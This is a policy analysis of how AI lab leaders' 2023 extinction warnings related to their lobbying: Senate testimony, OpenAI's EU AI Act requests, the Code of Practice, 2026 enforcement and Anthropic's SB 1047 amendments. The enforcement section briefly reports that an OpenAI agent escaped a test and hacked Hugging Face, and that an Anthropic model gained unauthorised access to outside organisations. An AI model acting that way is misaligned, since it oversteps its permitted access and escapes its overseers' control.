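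Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July, alongside Bengio and Russell. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he cited the statement and called the long-term risks "at least potentially real", but thought them too abstract for lawmakers to tackle directly. He worried more about the next two or three years, when he saw a substantial risk that AI could supply the missing steps in a large biological attack.

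Seven companies, including Anthropic, had promised the White House four days earlier that they would test their models. Amodei wanted Congress to require every new model to pass such tests before release. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, oversee the testing. He also accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

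Amodei himself asked why anyone would build a technology that frightens them. He answered that the benefits would be profound, that an American withdrawal would hand the technology to adversaries, and that the best defences against powerful AI often require powerful AI. Almost any lab could use the same answers to justify staying at the frontier, so they are little help in predicting how a particular lab will behave there.

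Both men described a binding rule that would be enforced before harm occurred, but neither endorsed a bill, so neither had yet given anything up. In late May, between the two hearings, Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's AI Act, though he softened the threat within days.

### What followed in the press and in government

The Center's press release was headed "Top AI Scientists Warn", but The New York Times wrote "Industry Leaders", DW wrote "Top AI executives", and the Los Angeles Times illustrated its report with a photograph of Altman. The press evidently found the executives more newsworthy, because researchers had been warning about AI for years and it was stranger to hear a warning from the people selling it. The executives weren't needed to get attention, though, since the March letter had made headlines around the world without them.

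Governments then began to treat extinction as a respectable subject. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how societies assess extreme risks, notes that the question reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud to the Parliament in September. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in October. Newspapers had led with the executives who signed it, but Sunak attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts.

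The statement's effect is hard to isolate because the executives already had access to heads of government. All three had met President Biden and Vice President Harris at the start of May. They met Sunak on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and the British government's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. They were probably invited more for the models their companies had built than for their warnings.

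At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not agree on licences or any other binding rule. They also commissioned an international scientific report, chaired by Bengio, which owes more to the scientists than to the executives and became a regular publication.

The US government did not create a licensing agency. Godsoe's *US Senate pt. II* records that Blumenthal told the July hearing he had concluded some kind of regulatory agency was needed. In September he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences for advanced models, but Congress never passed it. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but did not give officials the power to refuse a release. The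 2023 warnings got officials to listen to both the labs and their critics, but this reporting requirement was the only binding federal duty that soon followed, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Whom the public believes

Americans trust scientists on AI more than they trust executives. In May 2026 the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 adults for the Washington AI Network, a forum whose gala sponsors include Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the heads of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, also found that people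 trusted university researchers most for guidance on AI safety, although one in five trusted nobody.

The gap isn't always so wide. Fathom (2025), an AI policy non-profit, found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. Public trust in scientists also has limits. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* describes research that found the public had less confidence in AI scientists than in scientists generally. A survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that trust in scientists differed by party, even though AI itself was not a polarised issue.

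These polls mostly measure who people think should make decisions or give guidance, not whose warnings they would believe. Someone might not want Altman to write the rules but still take him seriously when he criticises his own product. People can also like an executive's proposal while distrusting executives. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, while 56% wanted a federal agency to do it and 14% did not. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, the think tank behind that poll, favours regulation.

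Engagious (2026), a message-testing firm, came closer to testing the warnings themselves. In its first script, the firm told people to worry about catastrophic risk because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced this appeal with a simple account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which had a sizeable persuasive effect. The firm rewrote its messages between rounds, so this wasn't a controlled comparison of messengers, but the results suggest that advocates should use a real event when they have one.

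Warnings of extinction may be a difficult way to mobilise people, whoever delivers them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group.

### Was the warning marketing?

Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had made this charge in March 2023, before the statement existed. He wrote that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI ...". The Los Angeles Times article *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated the line in its report on the statement. It also quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who saw a resemblance to Facebook's old approach of asking for regulation and then gaining a say in how lawmakers wrote it.

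An essay in Undark, a science magazine, added that action to "mitigate the risk" would probably amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly computer science labs, which would cost much less than repairing the damage AI was already doing to workers and the environment. Natasha Lomas, a journalist quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), noticed that OpenAI's chief had signed a call for risk mitigation but not one for a pause.

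Many signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had no AI products to sell. They included philosophers such as Peter Singer and Peter Railton, as well as Hinton, who had given up a job at Google. Some signatories with a commercial interest had voiced their fears about AI before they had a product. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman wrote the sentence that Blumenthal later read out. In 2011, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, called AI his number one risk for the century.

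*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that talk of extinction caused the investment boom. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the money, which then made people more worried about where AI was going.

All this is good evidence that the fear was sincere. It doesn't show why Altman chose to repeat it in 2023, and a sincere warning can still impress investors. But warning of extinction seems an unreliable way to promote a company, since observers can disagree about whether it helps or harms the company. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post came weeks before a share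 sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and people widely took it as either a public relations disaster or calculated "fear marketing".

### Would licences have shut out rivals?

Marcus, who supported licensing, warned at the May hearing of this kind of regulatory capture, in which the rules would do little except burden small developers until "only the big players" could comply. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting to capture the regulation of the AI industry. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had helped found Google's AI research team and now invested in start-ups, said that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

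LeCun also had a commercial interest to defend, because his employer, Meta, was giving away its own models. Altman had told the senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that a burden OpenAI could handle might be too much for a smaller company. A threshold of the kind Altman proposed largely addresses the worry about start-ups, as any exemption for small firms would.

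Altman's exemption answers the worry about open models much less well, because it covered them only while they were less capable than the leading systems. An agency can withdraw a licence from a company that runs its model on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A revocable licence would therefore be very hard to combine with open release at the frontier. In his testimony, Amodei similarly listed "uncontrolled release" alongside theft as a way dangerous models could spread. Safety advocates may well think that restricting open release is the purpose of the rule, but it would still have protected the labs that kept their models closed. Altman told the hearing that he saw some benefit in having few companies at the leading edge, because the government would have fewer to watch.

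### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made this accusation on the day of the statement. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted her complaint that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use, bias and pollution of the information ecosystem. An editorial in *Nature* soon urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords later concluded, similarly, that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although it could not rule out a catastrophe.

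Hendrycks had tried to head this off in the press release by asking governments to deal with misinformation and malicious use as well as extinction. Researchers can test whether people are able to worry about both kinds of risk at once.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various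 outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be, although only the third experiment used all three measures.

Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they raised the capability rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points, but this effect weakened when the researchers repeated the test.

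One result did favour the distraction theory. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest study found no such drop, and people in it thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

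This is strong evidence against the simple version of Bender's charge, in which frightened readers stop caring about bias or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about governments. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, and they had no budget or committee time to allocate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the experiments leave open questions about institutional agenda-setting and funding.

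The events of 2023 don't settle that question either. At Altman's hearing, the senators asked mainly about elections, jobs, copyright, local news, privacy and children. Biden's order covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as dangerous models. Amodei, however, devoted most of his testimony to biological weapons and national security, and gave present harms one paragraph on the grounds that they were "in the news every day". Attention in a hearing is limited, so a witness who focuses on one risk leaves less for others. That is a much milder complaint than Bender's, and it applies equally to a witness who talks only about copyright.

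### What the three leaders have said since

Hassabis has changed his position the least. In October 2023 he called for the world to treat AI's risks as seriously as climate change. In February 2025 he proposed an international research centre for the most advanced AI and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects. That July he declined to give odds of catastrophe but said they were "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible.

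Altman has moved much further. In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) summarized him as believing that AI would probably be great but that people must take care not to destroy humanity. In May 2025 he again testified before a Senate committee, and said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership, though he had asked for almost exactly that two years earlier. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he again suggested that the world might need something like the atomic energy agency for AI. He was still willing to support an international body, which would take many governments years to create, after rejecting the domestic approval that Congress could have imposed on OpenAI directly.

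Amodei has become more explicit about the danger while asking Congress for less. In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a broader category than extinction. In 2023 he had wanted models to pass safety tests before anyone could use them. In June 2025 he argued instead for a national transparency standard, which would require labs to publish how they test their models and manage the risks. There was a practical case for asking for less, since Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws and had shown no interest in licences. By late 2026 he was also arguing for slower development at the frontier.

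## OpenAI and the EU AI Act

When Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, OpenAI was already lobbying on the EU AI Act, which was much further along. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws and helps enforce them, had proposed the act in April 2021. Some of OpenAI's private requests later became public, so outsiders can compare them with the text legislators approved.

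### Why "high risk" mattered

Apart from its bans, the draft Act placed its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. They would have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and assess each system against the law's requirements before selling it. The law could therefore be enforced before a system caused harm.

Whether a system was high-risk depended on its purpose. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces this approach to a Commission policy paper of February 2020, where the test was whether both the sector and the intended use involved significant risks. An annex to the Act listed the high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing students.

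General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they had no single intended use. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, could write a poem or rank job applicants. Legislators had to decide whether to regulate only the company that turned such a model into a recruitment tool, or also the company that built the model. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cited a warning that exempting developers would put the whole burden on their customers, and that small businesses might be unable to comply. Google and Microsoft argued that whoever chose a high-risk use should bear the burden.

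The annex covered harms such as unfair hiring, but not catastrophic risk. The dispute still mattered to safety advocates because a developer is best placed to test its model for dangerous abilities and change how the model is trained.

### What OpenAI asked for

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, draws on documents the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the official record, they worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told TIME that the employees "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

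OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper that September to the Commission and the Council, which represents the EU's member governments. Its main request concerned a draft from the French government, which was then chairing the Council. The draft exempted providers of general-purpose AI that ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It suggested exempting providers that ruled out high-risk uses, checked periodically for possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

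OpenAI had found a real flaw in the draft. But the replacement it proposed would have required roughly what the company said it was already doing, and people could easily disagree about what "reasonable" meant.

OpenAI also wanted to drop an amendment from two committees of the European Parliament that would have added to the high-risk list any system whose text could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". That could have covered almost anything GPT-3 wrote. OpenAI wanted to rely instead on Article 52 of the Act, which required companies to disclose that content came from an AI.

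OpenAI also asked to be able to update its systems quickly. The draft required a new assessment for any "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety reasons, provided it had no reason to expect harm to anyone's health, safety or rights. If harm did appear, the provider would undo the change and have it assessed. This was a sensible concern for a company that constantly adjusts its models, although OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the assessments might not apply to it.

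Other requests were about education and employment. One customer used GPT-3 to write job descriptions, and OpenAI feared that this would count as "advertising vacancies", a high-risk use. It had the same concern about drafting exam questions for a teacher to edit. It proposed limiting both categories to systems with a material effect on someone's opportunities. It also asked for a faster way to add new high-risk uses and remove those that had proved safe, which TIME did not report. Adding uses faster was the only request that could have made the law stricter.

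### What Parliament approved

Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, with 499 in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The result was Parliament's opening position for negotiations with the Council, although TIME called it the final text. The European Parliament (2024) later published every amendment, so readers can check each request.

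| OpenAI's request | Parliament's text of June 2023 | Did OpenAI get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose providers that rule out high-risk uses and guard against misuse | No automatic high-risk label, but separate duties for every provider of a "foundation model" | Partly |
| Drop the high-risk entry for human-seeming content | No such entry; generative models must follow the disclosure rule in Article 52 | Yes |
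| Allow safety updates without a new assessment | No safety exemption, though changes planned in the original risk assessment no longer count | Mostly not |
| Keep the drafting of job descriptions out of the high-risk list | "Advertising vacancies" becomes "placing targeted job advertisements" | Yes |
| Keep the drafting of exam questions out of the list | "Assessing students" stays, and Parliament adds two more uses in education | Not directly |
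| Make the list quicker to change | The Commission may add, modify or remove uses | Largely |

Parliament also added a filter for the whole list, so that a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify the authorities, who would have three months to object, and misclassification could lead to a fine. Under the filter, AI used for exam questions would probably not have counted as high-risk. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told TIME that the filter "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

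Parliament used the term "foundation models" for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The new duties on their developers were lighter than the high-risk rules but stricter than the conditions OpenAI had offered. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release, involve independent experts, test the model throughout development and register it in an EU database. Makers of generative models would also have to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Developers could not avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in the model's instructions.

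### Altman's threat and OpenAI's defence

About three weeks before Parliament's vote, during a world tour on which he repeatedly called for global regulation, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act, but he soon said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. His threat was conditional, and a company that cannot comply with a law does have to leave, but the remark still put pressure on legislators whose voters had just discovered ChatGPT. Parliament kept the duties on foundation models anyway.

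OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for the white paper and that it had commented on the draft as it stood at the time. A spokesperson said the company supported the separate category for foundation models and the EU's goal of safe AI.

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, reviewed the white paper for TIME. "They got what they asked for," she said of the amendment on human-seeming content. She thought OpenAI had used talk of public benefit to mask a financial interest. The texts support her claim about the result, but they don't establish OpenAI's motive. The amendment was also badly drafted if it put poems in the same category as software that rejects job applicants.

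Leufer summarised the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that companies boast about their safety measures but refuse to be legally bound to them. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which offered to make periodic checks and mitigation a legal condition of its exemption. But he was right that OpenAI wanted its existing precautions to exempt it from the stricter rules.

Altman's call for licences doesn't strictly contradict the white paper, since someone can think that GPT-3 needs light rules and that much more powerful models need a licence. But OpenAI asked for relief for general-purpose systems of any size, and it neither proposed a stricter tier for more capable ones nor mentioned catastrophic risk. Almost all of its detailed requests would have reduced its own obligations, which a strategic company would ask for, but so would many sincere ones.

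### Did the lobbying work?

The documents and amendments don't show that OpenAI's requests caused the changes to the Act. Google and Microsoft, both much larger than OpenAI, were making the same main argument. So was the US government, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). In October 2022 American officials told the EU that applying the Act's risk-management rules to all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible".

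OpenAI changed the debate by releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months after the white paper. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how the popularity of systems like ChatGPT surprised EU legislators. That surprise probably contributed more to the duties on foundation models than anything OpenAI wrote to officials.

Parliament largely ignored OpenAI's most distinctive request, an exemption for safety updates that reflected the company's habit of releasing a model and then adjusting it. This suggests that the white paper was not decisive. OpenAI did best where other companies wanted the same thing or the draft had an obvious flaw. The change to "advertising vacancies" is the most likely example of direct influence because OpenAI had complained about that exact phrase, but other employers and software companies had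 reason to complain too. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of intent is good and the evidence of cause is weak, and people still disagree about whether the public lost anything.

### The final rules and the Code of Practice

In November 2023, after Parliament's vote, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct. France and Germany had their own AI start-ups to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Negotiators rejected the idea the next month, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

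*General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that the final Act has two tiers. Developers of all general-purpose models have duties on documentation and copyright. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Unlike Altman's Senate proposal, the Act does not require a licence to release such a model.

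The Act left the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance some other way.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. The Decoder reported that Google signed despite objecting to requirements that went beyond existing copyright law, delays in approval and the disclosure of trade secrets. Google also warned that the Act and the Code might slow AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and the company said Europe was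 "heading down the wrong path" (Kroet, 2025). No Chinese lab appears on the Commission's list of signatories.

Signing the EU Code of Practice placed little burden on OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had safety frameworks. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gave labs the same reason to sign whether they were sincere about safety or acting strategically. Safety advocates still gained something, because a signatory that abandons the Code has to satisfy the regulator anyway.

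### Enforcement in 2026

The high-risk rules that OpenAI tried to avoid have not yet taken effect. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order their withdrawal and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The unit that evaluates the models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

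OpenAI's public position is now supportive. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, OpenAI endorsed the Code and asked for rules that were "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". The post did not mention that one of OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

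Anthropic has also signed the Code, but it has sometimes been slow to co-operate. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, after months of EU requests. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google remains a signatory, xAI has accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta still has not signed.

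The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Some lawyers think the incidents fall outside the Act because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the case may depend on whether an accidental escape counts as such testing. Parliament's text of June 2023 already contained a version of this exemption, and OpenAI had not asked for it in the white paper.

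## California's SB 1047: one lab opposed it, another amended it

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk from AI. Wiener represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Altman and Amodei had described rules they wanted at the 2023 hearings, and now their companies had to take a position on a specific bill. Both companies' letters are public, and Anthropic's lists 15 changes that readers can check against the version the legislature passed.

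### What the bill first required

SB 1047 had three official sponsors, which in California can be outside groups that help develop a bill and campaign for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the group that organised the 2023 extinction statement. Encode Justice is a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security California Action works mainly on economic policy. The state Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1.

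The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill on 18 June, before Anthropic's amendments. The main duties applied to developers of "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The committee knew of no existing model that large. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a tenth as many operations, with no minimum cost.

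The bill was about "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, much like a lab's own safety framework. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to be able to shut down every copy of the model it controlled. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and from 2028 it would need a certificate from an outside auditor. The bill was milder than Altman's licensing proposal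 because no official had to approve a release.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' yearly certifications, accredit auditors, write guidance and advise the attorney general on possible violations. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. A court could order a full shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but the committee's summary mentions no such condition for the fines. Under the bill's pre-harm enforcement, a company that had spent $200 million on a model, excluding labour, could therefore owe up to $20 million for an inadequate protocol.

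The bill barred employers from punishing employees who reported violations to the attorney general. It required cloud companies to check the identity of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Another clause, which had little to do with catastrophes, required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices.

### Anthropic's terms

On 23 July Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which was to consider the bill next. Anthropic (2024) did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes in the letter. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result.

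Anthropic agreed with the sponsors that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It wrote that its own Responsible Scaling Policy had proved a reasonable burden for any company able to afford a covered model. It wanted every such company to have a plan, to be honest about it and to have an incentive to make it work.

Anthropic objected mainly to the state enforcing standards before any harm had occurred. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own policy, and the first time they applied it to a product they found many ambiguities. If the company with the most practice was still learning, officials who had never trained a frontier model might easily require the wrong precautions. Anthropic proposed "deterrence" instead. Each company would choose the contents of its protocol, and the state would punish companies that didn't publish a protocol, didn't follow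 it or lied about it. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the company was liable.

This would have made AI developers responsible for more than most manufacturers are. Anthropic pointed out that no court would blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist had planned on a laptop, because the maker could not have prevented it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to stop it.

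The position was still a retreat from Amodei's 2023 testimony, in which he called for mandatory tests before release. This was partly because he had wanted a federal agency to oversee the tests, and Anthropic had less faith in a new state office. But if nobody yet knows which precautions work, a federal regulator has the same problem as a state one.

### What Anthropic got

Wiener announced amendments on 15 August and said they took Anthropic's concerns into account. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text both chambers passed on 28 and 29 August. Anthropic treated the first six requests as major. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.

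| Anthropic's request | Text passed in August | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines based on training costs require harm, theft or an imminent threat; the attorney general can seek a court order over any violation | Largely adopted |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in liability after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance", and the protocol's quality is one test of it | Adopted |
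| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division gone; an existing agency, with a nine-member board, issues guidance and audit rules | Largely adopted |
| Drop the uniform pricing rule | Gone | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Checks stay | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Also covers any AI model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer has broken no law | Refused |
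| Ask for less precise and reproducible testing plans | Developers must record enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, but only "as and when reasonably possible" | Partly adopted |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the required assessment | The duties before use exempt "reasonable evaluation" | Adopted |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Gone | Adopted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete its catch-all category | Catch-all stays; no military exclusion, though duties give way to conflicting federal contracts | Mostly refused |
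| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing documents with the division | Developers publish it, but also send it to the attorney general, who can demand the full version | Largely adopted |
| Drop whistleblower duties that involve contractors | Some duties now cover only contractors' staff who work on covered models | Partly adopted |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | A $10 million minimum, without the 10% alternative | Partly adopted |
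| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | No mention of either; courts may grant any relief they consider appropriate | Partly adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents, up from 72 hours | 72 hours stays | Refused |

Legislators adopted four of Anthropic's 15 requests outright, adopted seven largely or partly, and rejected or nearly rejected the other four. Anthropic later described the bill as "halfway" between the original and its own version, which is fair if all the requests count equally. Weighted by importance, the company did better than half, because it got most of what it wanted on its two main objections, the fines and the division.

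The final bill was weaker than Anthropic's proposal on one point. Anthropic had wanted the state to keep the power to act before any harm occurred against companies that published no protocol or lied about it, although it did not specify a penalty. Under the August text, the attorney general could take such a company to court, but could not collect a fine based on training costs without harm or an imminent threat. A judge could still order the company to write a proper protocol or hold back a dangerous model, and a company that disobeyed would be in contempt of court.

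The bill also became stricter in places. Developers now had to publish their protocols, with redactions, and yearly outside audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, cites a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81% chance of an audit costing less than $500,000. That amount would be at most 0.5% of the cost of training the cheapest covered model.

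Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI considered Wiener's amendments "more about optics than substance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He thought they appeased a couple of leading companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the newspaper that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass.

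### Anthropic's letter to the governor

Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, a week before the final votes. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that the letter was not an endorsement. This was consistent with the July terms, since Wiener had made only some of the changes.

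Most of Amodei's reasons favoured the bill. He pointed out that some companies still had no safety framework, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. He thought the bill would fix this with "very little downside" and give companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk. He also called compliance feasible. He expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years, and although federal rules might be better in theory, he doubted that Congress would act in time.

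Amodei's remaining worries included the audits, because a state agency could now write binding rules for auditors. He also worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, which he called "a vector for overreach". He repeated the complaints about cloud checks, reporting deadlines and whistleblowers, but thought the burdens would be manageable if officials used their powers judiciously. He partly blamed the bill's supporters for the scale of the opposition, because they had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens.

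Anthropic did not risk very much by sending the letter, since it already did much of what the bill required, and the law would have made rivals catch up. But the letter put it at odds with Amazon and Google, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and opposed the bill. Some technology investors reacted angrily, and Garry Tan, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, suggested that Anthropic's customers would notice its position.

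### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI publicly opposed the bill on the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the company supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but thought the federal government should set the rules (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, and that federal agencies have the expertise and the intelligence to deal with them. If states competed for the few people who understand these risks, he argued, every agency would have fewer of them. Kwon also warned that different state laws would create a "patchwork", and that companies and engineers might leave California.

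Parts of this argument are reasonable. Even Amodei accepted that federal rules might be better in theory, and the argument was consistent with Altman's earlier call for a national licensing agency. But the three bills in Congress that Kwon said OpenAI supported would have funded research and education and strengthened the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. None would have placed a binding safety duty on OpenAI. Kwon also praised President Biden's executive order, which did include a binding reporting duty.

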